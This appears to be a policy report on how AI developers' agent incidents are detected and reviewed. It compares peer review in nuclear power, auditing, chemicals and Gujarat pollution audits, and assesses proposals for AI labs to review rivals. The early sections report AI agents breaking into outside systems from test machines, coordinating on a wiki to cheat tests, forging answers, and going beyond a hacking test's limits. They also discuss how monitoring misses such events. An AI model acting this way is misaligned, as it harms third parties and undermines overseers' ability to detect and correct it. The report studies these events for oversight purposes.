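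On-site reviewers would have had the best chance of finding the fault, provided they looked in the right place. Anthropic found its three incidents in six runs out of 141,006. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. But a reviewer could have found the fault without reading any transcripts, by trying to open an outside website from a test machine.

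Timing also limits what a review can find. METR's pilot study of internal agents at OpenAI and three other developers covered February and March. OpenAI dates the first stray file its agents left in the software service to 20 April and the first message to 12 May. A visit in March could have found the shared login, but not the later alerts that staff played down. This is a reason to use evaluators who stay at the developer, or a reviewer who returns whenever an alert reaches a set level of severity.

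### Why incident counts are poor scores

Anthropic had three incidents here and OpenAI two, but Anthropic's three came from six runs, while OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face alone involved about 700 agents. Neither company has published the total number of runs in which its agents could have done something similar. Anthropic's six runs were among 141,006 that it reviewed, a rate of about one in 23,500, but that review covered only hacking tests. METR reports that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in the July tests, which is too vague to calculate a rate.

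Companies also decide what to disclose. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. The agents had used the site to share tips on cheating in tests (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI replied that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Australia's planned law would require developers to report it immediately, but disclosure there is still voluntary (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*).

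Victims can't be relied on to detect breaches that developers miss. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs, and neither had the Australian government. The public knows about the breaches these victims missed only because the developers searched their own records, so a company that never searched would appear to have had none.

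A hypothetical example shows how much uneven detection can distort a comparison. Suppose two companies each run ten million agents. Company X's agents break into outside systems 20 times, but X does little to look for such cases and finds only two. Company Y's agents break in five times, and Y finds four. Y therefore reports twice as many incidents as X, even though it had a quarter as many.

### Rates and delays to request

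A reviewer could correct the comparison between X and Y by staging harmless breaches and counting how many each company notices. If X notices 10 of 100 and Y notices 80, the estimated total is about 20 real breaches for X, which has two known cases, and about five for Y, which has four. The staged breaches would have to resemble real ones, and the estimates would be very uncertain because there are so few known cases, but they would at least rank the companies correctly.

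A reviewer should therefore ask each developer for:

- the number of agent runs, split by whether the agent could reach the internet and whether the usual safeguards were on
- the share of those runs that the developer has searched for misbehaviour, and how
- the number of attempts to get past a boundary per million runs, including failed ones
- the share of staged breaches that set off an alert, and the share of alerts after which staff stopped the run
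- the time from each event to the first alert, from the alert to a decision by someone with authority to stop the run, and from discovery to a warning that the victim acknowledged.

The longest delays should appear next to the typical ones. Even then, the figures will look too good, because they leave out incidents the company has not yet found. At the end of June, a list of known delays would have omitted both the Medicare breach and Anthropic's case from April.

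The reviewer can check some of these figures against the developers' new rules. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects worrying activity. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The share of alerts that meet these deadlines would measure compliance, but the reviewer also needs the staged breaches to find out whether the monitoring catches the right things.

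### When the test is the danger

All three cases arose while a developer was testing its own models, but official testers have had similar problems. According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. Axios counts 19 actions in that test aimed at hacking outsiders. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

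Hacking tests are inherently risky because testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most capable, which leaves containment as the only protection. Any peer or auditor that runs such tests takes on the same risk and needs a review of its own containment. Before starting, the developer and the tester should agree in writing on whether the machines are online, which systems are in scope, who watches the logs, when to stop and whom to warn.

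A badly built test can also push models towards misconduct and spoil its own results. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. METR also believes OpenAI had not built the check the agents feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting their forged answers. A reviewer who saw only the final scores would then have mistaken cheating for skill.

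## How rival and paid assessors have behaved in other industries

AI developers have hardly any record of reviewing one another, and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI only started work in autumn 2026. Older industries have run comparable schemes for decades. Nuclear operators and American audit firms reviewed others in their own industry. American chemical companies wrote a common code of conduct, but at first each company assessed its own compliance. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors until an experiment stopped about half of them from doing either.

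### Nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review their plants, which the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already inspected. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities recognised that each one's actions affect all the others. They gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change, although each member remains solely responsible for running its plants safely. In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to organise similar reviews in other countries.

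INPO's teams combine its own staff with people on loan from other plants. Bradshaw (2021), a union official, described one visit in a notice to members at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York state. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following work crews from every group on the site. At a closing meeting they reported five strengths and two areas for improvement, and promised a final report in about a month. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 4.

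In a pilot at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, INPO divided the work differently, according to Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019). The full team spent one week at the plant and a second in Atlanta, where it read documents and began its report. In the third week, a smaller team returned to the plant to check the findings. The return visit gives the evaluators a chance to correct mistakes before the report is final.

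Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, incidents and power output. Managers can use the data to compare the reactors at one plant, and head offices can use it to compare their plants with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). If INPO finds a large enough gap during a visit or in the data, it writes it up as an "area for improvement".

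INPO keeps its grades confidential, but Bradshaw's notice told union members that their plant had a 2. The most important audience for the grades is the chief executives of the other utilities, who hear how each plant has done at a closed yearly meeting. An executive whose plant has a bad grade has to face colleagues who could all suffer from an accident there. INPO can also take its concerns to the utility's board. In 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the utility's board to blame its senior management, and the top two executives left.

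American utilities also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that can charge its members extra premiums after heavy losses. The insurer wants each plant it insures to present about the same risk, according to slides by McArdle (2020). Writers on INPO often say that a bad grade raises a plant's premium, but the slides do not confirm this. Even if grades don't affect premiums, the plants are financially linked, because American law requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if the claims from one accident exceed the operator's own liability cover.

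INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox call the NRC a "gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO. INPO seldom called on the NRC. Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 1991 that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports and that their agreements were not legally binding. This distance probably made plant staff more willing to talk to INPO, but it also meant that the NRC could overlook a problem INPO had already recorded.

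American nuclear plants have run much better since 1979. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans after Three Mile Island, utilities learned from experience, and owners closed some of the worst reactors. Every American utility with a reactor joined INPO, so, as with FATF, researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

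The absence of another meltdown in the United States since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that INPO improved safety than it seems. American water-cooled power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for over 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10% chance of falling in the earlier period. The utilities also founded INPO because of the accident, so any before-and-after comparison starts from an unusually bad year.

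Two failures show what reviewers could miss. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the coolant. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The owner, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million. Reviewers who accepted the company's account of its own inspections could not have found the hole, because someone had to clean the lid and look at it.

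In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan with waves more than twice as high as its owner, Tepco, had planned for. Tepco belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviews concentrated on how well staff ran a plant, so a plant could follow every operating rule and do well in its review even if its site was easy to flood. WANO later extended its reviews to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design, and cut the maximum interval between them from six years to four.

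### Audit firms

American audit firms also reviewed one another, but unlike the utilities, they competed for customers. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the profession regulated itself through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) describes the system. Every firm that audited companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to undergo a review every three years. The firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, go through an association of audit firms, or choose another firm to do the work. In Hilary and Lennox's sample of 1,001 reviews, 914 were done by a firm that the reviewed firm had chosen. The AICPA did not allow a firm to review its own reviewer, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches of this rule.

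The reviewers assessed whether a firm's system of quality control was well designed and whether the firm followed it, including on matters such as independence, training and the choice of clients. They interviewed staff and read a sample of the firm's audit papers, but they did not directly test whether the audits were right. A firm could improve its chances of a good review by tidying its paperwork and coaching its staff on what to say.

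Even so, some reviews were harsh. Reviewers could issue a clean opinion, an unmodified opinion that listed significant weaknesses, or, for serious problems, a modified or adverse opinion. The AICPA published all of these opinions. One adverse opinion reported that five of the six audits examined were substandard.

Peer review among accounting firms lost its credibility after Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and inflated its profits, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. Deloitte & Touche, another of the five, had been reviewing Andersen that year and gave it a clean opinion within weeks of the bankruptcy. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

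Deloitte may have missed the problems at Andersen without meaning to protect a rival, since Andersen had thousands of clients and a reviewer who samples a few hundred audits can easily miss a disastrous one. But readers of a clean opinion were unlikely to realize this. The Public Oversight Board, which had supervised the reviews, conceded in 2002 that people saw them as "clubby" and not rigorous enough. A former SEC chairman told the Senate that the process was "too incestuous". Congress replaced peer review for the auditors of public companies with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

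Researchers have judged the reviews more favorably than Congress did. Hilary and Lennox used reviews from 1997 to 2003 to test whether clients acted on the opinions, counting how many SEC-registered clients each firm gained and lost in the following year.

| Opinion | Net change in clients over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Clean | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with significant weaknesses | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | −6.8% |

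Clients who left the bad firms were probably responding to new information from the reviewers, rather than to faults they already knew about. Hilary and Lennox found no significant association between a reviewer's opinion and changes in a firm's clients in the 12 months before the opinion came out. They also found that clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, but not to those they could.

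However, the median firm in this sample had only 25 staff and one SEC-registered client, and three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients. Hilary and Lennox also left out Andersen because its review finished as the scandal began to unfold. Their results are therefore good evidence that small firms reviewed one another with some honesty, but very weak evidence about the five largest firms, where a bad audit could do the most damage. Hilary and Lennox also acknowledge that reviewers may have missed serious weaknesses.

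Client choices are only an indirect measure of audit quality. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel used a more direct one in a 2009 study, which drew on the records of a company that insured local and regional audit firms against malpractice claims. They found that peer review results helped to predict which firms would face claims, though this evidence too is about smaller firms.

Lennox and Pittman's *Auditing the auditors* (2010) compared peer review with the government-backed PCAOB inspections that replaced it. They found that clients did not regard the PCAOB's reports as a useful sign of audit quality. One reason is that the PCAOB gives no overall verdict. The law also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Peer review continued in a narrower form, and its reports also became less informative. Lennox told the business magazine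 CFO that he still saw value in peer reviews because they give an overall verdict. Replacing peer reviewers with more independent inspectors can therefore leave the public less well informed if the inspectors publish less.

The PCAOB seems to have found the old peer reviews useful. According to a summary by Lennox and Pittman, it relied on them to pick out weaker firms in its first round of inspections. Hilary and Lennox note that PCAOB inspectors, like the peer reviewers, interview staff and read documents, and that firms know in advance when an inspection is coming.

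This evidence does not settle whether peer review or PCAOB inspection produces better audits. *How should the auditors be audited* (DeFond, 2010) explains what Lennox and Pittman's comparison establishes and what it doesn't. A report that clients ignore may still pressure an audit firm to improve. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reviews the research on both systems and finds conflicting results. The three studies described here mostly support the view that peer reviews contained real information, contrary to the view of politicians, who judged the system by Enron.

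### Chemical companies

The chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme had no reviewers for its first decade or so. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched it in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Public distrust is a common motive for such schemes. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that the codes emerged in industries that the public saw as dangerous or untrustworthy.

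Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required practices rather than results. One required companies to keep reducing waste and emissions but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

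King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so they could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, three years before the programme took effect and seven years after. They used 246 chemicals and gave more weight to the more toxic ones. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They estimated each factory's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that level.

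The companies that joined polluted more than others of their size in the same branches of the industry. They were also larger and better known. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. That result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

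King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Members could point to the programme when neighbours or campaigners complained, and outsiders could not tell whether a company had changed anything. This gave careless companies a reason to join and less reason to make an effort once they had joined.

Several objections to the study have some merit. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. If members reported their emissions more fully than non-members, the comparison would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may also have improved things the study didn't measure, such as accidents and worker injuries. The statistical models explain only a small part of why some companies improved faster than others. Even so, a programme with over 100 required practices should have had some detectable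 effect on its members' emissions.

By 2002, the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in a trade magazine, praised the programme's move to mandatory compliance and auditing. King and Lenox's research may have contributed to the reform, since Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits it with a direct role.

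Outside checks made it harder for a company to join and do nothing. But an auditor of a management system mainly checks whether a company sets targets, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes. A company can do all of this and still have high emissions. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so they can't show whether certified members went on to pollute less. Meanwhile, the association became less open in another way. A former member of its Public Advisory Panel, who writes The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, says it abolished the panel in 2000 and a successor body in 2006.

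### Paid auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, because researchers could assign the rules at random. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

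The system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Everyone involved still thought the reports were unreliable. An honest audit cost up to 40,000 rupees, but factories in the study paid about 24,000 (roughly $480 at the time), so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

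Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and applied four changes to a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
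- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

If the colleges chose independently whether to repeat each reading, they would have had an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten readings that an auditor had falsified.

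The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at factories in the other half, where the old rules applied. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. A result just under the limit avoids a penalty and attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

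The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied. Incompetence therefore can't explain the old results, and neither can a few dishonest firms that the experiment happened to exclude. But Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of factories just below the limit for particulates, when only 14% belonged there.

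About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are given less weight.

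The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. With higher fees but no repeat readings, for example, auditors could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that factories and auditors might eventually have found ways to corrupt the people who repeated the readings.

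They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The more important finding for other industries is that ordinary safeguards did little good while factories could choose their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements. Gujarat already had qualified auditors, a limit on how long they could serve one client and a threat to strike them off.

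### What honest reviews had in common

The table compares the schemes on the points where they differ most.

| Scheme | Who chose the assessor | What the assessor examined | Cost of a bad result | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO | Staff at work, equipment, operating data | Pressure from other chief executives, with the regulator in the background | Plants improved, for several possible reasons; missed Davis-Besse |
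| Audit-firm reviews | Usually the firm under review | Procedures and a sample of past work | Lost clients | Informative about small firms; passed Andersen |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nobody, since members assessed themselves | The company's own account of its progress | Almost none | Members improved no faster than others |
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | Pollution, in theory | Penalties, which false reports avoided | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
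| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Pollution, with a fifth of the readings repeated | Penalties for the dirtiest factories, lower fees for inaccurate auditors | About 80% fewer false reports |

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but the clearest contrast is in the consequences firms faced. Responsible Care had the most detailed rules and the weakest penalties, and its members' emissions showed no benefit. In Gujarat, factories cut pollution only where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Reviews of audit firms had consequences because the AICPA published them and clients could switch firms. In the Tuck School's article, King similarly finds that effective schemes rely on pressure from a government or campaign groups and on an impartial check of compliance, and that they give members a forum for changing the rules.

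It's less clear how much harm results from letting a company choose its own assessor. In Gujarat, where factories chose their auditors, the results were terrible. Most audit firms also chose their reviewers, yet the reviewers' opinions still contained useful information. Factories paid their auditors every year, and an auditor could lose that income by being honest. Audit firms were reviewed only once every three years, and most reviewers made their living from other work. The published opinions also named the reviewing firm, so passing a bad audit firm could damage the reviewer's reputation. But explaining the results this way is a guess about motives, which the studies did not test.

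Only the Gujarat experiment regularly checked whether the assessors were right. The old audits there reported 93% of factories within the particulate limit, which would have looked like a success without the repeat readings. There was no comparable check at Davis-Besse, where everyone relied on the owner's inspections, or in the reviews of audit firms, where reviewers read the files of past audits but did not redo them. An accountant's judgement is much harder to repeat than a particulate reading. Assessors who can't repeat the work have less protection against a company that prepares well for the visit.

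### How special nuclear power was

People who favour peer review often cite INPO as the model. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), for example, draws lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation. But American utilities had unusual reasons to be frank with each other. When they founded INPO, most sold electricity as regional monopolies at prices the state approved, so a manager could show a visitor from another utility how the plant trained its operators without losing customers. King and Lenox list this lack of competition among the reasons for INPO's success, along with the small number of companies and the threat of the regulator.

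A utility also stood to lose from an accident at another company's plant. It could face higher insurance costs, a share of the damages, new regulations and public demands to close its own reactors. An audit firm, by contrast, could gain from a rival's failure. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, and the other large firms could take them on. So many clients moved that Hilary and Lennox had to remove them from their data to avoid distorting the results. Where firms can gain from a rival's failure, a reviewer may be tempted to be too harsh as well as too lenient, although the record of audit firms contains more complaints about leniency.

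A shared reputation isn't enough to make companies regulate themselves effectively. Chemical companies also shared one after Bhopal, and it led them to found Responsible Care, but members did not cut their emissions faster than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that pollution harmed the companies mainly through public opinion, so their association could help them by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. Nuclear operators could not protect themselves that way, because publicity could not have made up for a second meltdown.

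Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and some nuclear plants now have to compete with other producers to sell their power. INPO's reviews survived the change, which suggests that they don't depend entirely on plants having a monopoly. But this is a mild test, because electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from, so a visiting engineer who learns how a competitor maintains its pumps can't use that knowledge to offer customers a better product.

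Because an accident at one plant hurts every operator, operators also have a reason to keep bad news among themselves. If the public learned that one plant was dangerous, it might turn against all of them. Confidential grades encourage staff to speak openly, but they also protect the industry, and an outsider can't tell which of these is the reason for keeping a particular problem secret. The secrecy matters less in a country where a strong regulator has its own inspectors at every plant. Where the regulator is weak, the other operators may be the only people who know that a plant has a bad grade.

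## Plans for AI developers to review one another, and their conflicts of interest

AI developers compete far more directly than nuclear plants do. In 2026 Elon Musk nevertheless proposed that developers test one another's models before release, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards body. Neither plan was known to be in operation by 4 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how rivals would behave as regular reviewers.

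### The proposals

Musk first described his idea in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Musk wanted the leading companies to discuss safety on a call every few weeks and to give rivals a week or two with each new model before release. The government would act only if a company had a known security problem and was not fixing it. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready.

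This would go well beyond what the companies do now. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats but don't share unreleased models, and Musk's company, xAI, is not a member. The 2025 pilot between Anthropic and OpenAI also covered only models already on sale.

In September, Musk made a more specific proposal that each company let its competitors run a test harness on its models, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, which relays a CNBC report. A harness is software that gives a model a set of tasks and records how it does. The companies he listed included xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. He compared the current system to marking your own homework, and conceded that having competitors mark it might not be perfect. He said his rivals had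 not accepted the idea.

Musk's plan would provide evidence of effectiveness, because a harness measures how a model behaves. It would show very little about compliance, such as whether the right person approved a release.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach in July, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, and nearly all of those that deal with the public must belong to it. FINRA's own staff, rather than other brokerage firms, inspect the members and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

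Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay on slowing AI development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It follows FINRA's model, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it for now when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

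The fullest description of SAFA's duties is in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, set qualifications for auditors and write guidelines for reporting incidents. It would also define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, which could make the vaguest safety frameworks easier to check. Members of the companies' working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some wanted it to because they thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

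OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The reported name, duties and timetable come only from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but that report was still unconfirmed on 4 December.

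Anthropic has meanwhile asked for a stronger measure, a law that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Its chief executive outlines the law in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), so the plan does not depend on competitors.

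### What rivals could add

Other frontier developers probably know more than anyone else about how frontier models go wrong. An engineer who has spent months stopping one model from cheating on programming tasks will have a good idea of where to look for the same problem in another.

Rival developers also have the computing power to run large numbers of tests. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 tests. If each test is a long agent run that costs $20, the total is $600,000 for one safeguard on one model. A leading developer could probably absorb that, but a small nonprofit would struggle to pay it for every release.

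The most distinctive advantage of review by competitors is their motive to find faults. A rival that finds a serious fault may win customers, whereas an auditor that finds one may lose a client. Musk's claim that competitors can "keep each other honest" rests on this difference, and it has some force. A competitor's testers would also be happy to keep looking for faults when the company's own testers want to finish and ship the model.

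The reviewers would have only a week or two, though. That is five to ten business days, at most half the time that SecureBio's voluntary standard often calls for. And if developers' blind spots are as similar as their models' are, a second developer may miss the same faults as the first.

### Who would gain from a bad review

A developer reviewing a rival has a motive both to find faults and to invent them. The table lists this conflict of interest and four others, with the signs an outsider could look for.

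| Conflict | Who gains | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual leniency | Both companies | Rivals report few serious faults, and later tests or incidents reveal faults they should have caught |
| Exaggerated findings | The reviewer and other competitors | Independent testers can't reproduce the findings, and close competitors get the worst reports |
| Learning secrets | The reviewer | Reviewers ask for details the test doesn't need, or their employer's next model copies an unusual feature |
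| Delaying a release | The reviewer, above all before its own launch | Requests for more time cluster around the reviewer's launch dates |
| Rules that keep others out | The companies that wrote the rules | The rules cost small or open-model developers much more without a matching gain in safety |

None of these signs is proof. A reviewer may report few faults because the model has few, and two companies can develop the same feature independently. An outsider would need many reviews to see a pattern, and a handful of developers won't produce many.

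Engineers on loan from a developer may own shares in it, which makes exaggeration more tempting because safety news can move share prices quickly. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10% in Japan on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, according to La Tercera. Someone who knew of a bad finding before publication could also make money by trading on it.

Personal hostility is a problem too. Musk has been fighting OpenAI in court over its conversion to a for-profit company. He told The Economist that he and Sam Altman could put their differences aside, but many readers would dismiss a harsh report from xAI on an OpenAI model even if every finding were correct.

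Early access gives away secrets even if the reviewer sees only a model's answers. Competitors would learn what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, so they could bring forward a launch or cut their prices. They could also train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants stricter measures against distillation and an end to remote access from China to data centres. He seems unlikely to give Chinese competitors his company's next model to test.

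A company with a weaker model would also learn more from seeing the leader's model than the leader would learn in return, which may be one reason Musk's rivals haven't agreed.

A reviewer without the power to block a release could still delay it by reporting a serious fault on the last day and asking for more time to investigate. Few executives would want to explain later why they had ignored such a warning. A strict deadline would prevent this tactic, but it would also help a developer that wanted to shorten the review by granting access late.

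Members of standards bodies write rules that non-members may have to follow, which creates a slower conflict of interest. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His objection deserves attention, but Cohere has its own interest in lighter rules because its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 in the 65-criterion study.

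Developers of open-weight models are especially vulnerable to these conflicts of interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, a company that serves its model from its own computers could comply, but one that had let people download the model could not, because it can't recall the copies.

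Such a rule might still be justified, since a release that nobody can reverse calls for more caution. A rule that sets a result, such as a maximum failure rate, would apply to both kinds of developer and let each look for its own way to meet it. Requiring a particular method, such as monitoring all customers, would exclude open models however safe they were.

### When leniency pays

In this invented example, companies A and B review each other's new models, and each model has a serious fault. Each company finds the other's fault and decides whether to report it. A company loses 5 points if its rival reports the fault in its model, because it has to delay its release and loses customers. It gains 2 points if it reports the rival's fault, because some of the rival's customers switch to it.

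| | B reports A's fault | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A reports B's fault | A −3, B −3 | A +2, B −5 |
| A keeps quiet | A −5, B +2 | A 0, B 0 |

If there is only one review, A does better by reporting, whether or not B does. A gets 2 instead of 0 if B keeps quiet, and −3 instead of −5 if B reports. B faces the same choice, so both report. Musk's argument holds in this case.

Regular reviews can reverse the result. Suppose each review has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the companies can expect ten in all, and both models have a fault every time. If A reports B's fault in the first review, B retaliates by reporting A's in every later one, and A keeps reporting B's. A gains 2 points in the first review but loses 3 in each of the nine later reviews it can expect, for a total of −25. If both keep quiet throughout, A gets 0. Fear of retaliation is therefore enough to keep both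 companies quiet, without either having to propose a secret deal.

Hidden faults sometimes come out later, through an incident, an independent test or an employee who speaks up. Suppose a reviewer loses 10 points when people learn that it hid a fault.

| | A and B always keep quiet | A reports, and both report from then on |
|---|---|---|
| One review, no later discovery | 0 | +2 |
| Ten expected reviews, no later discovery | 0 | −25 |
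| Ten expected reviews, 10% of hidden faults come out | −10 | −25 |
| Ten expected reviews, 30% of hidden faults come out | −30 | −25 |

(The numbers are A's total points. In the first row of results, there are no later reviews in which B could retaliate.)

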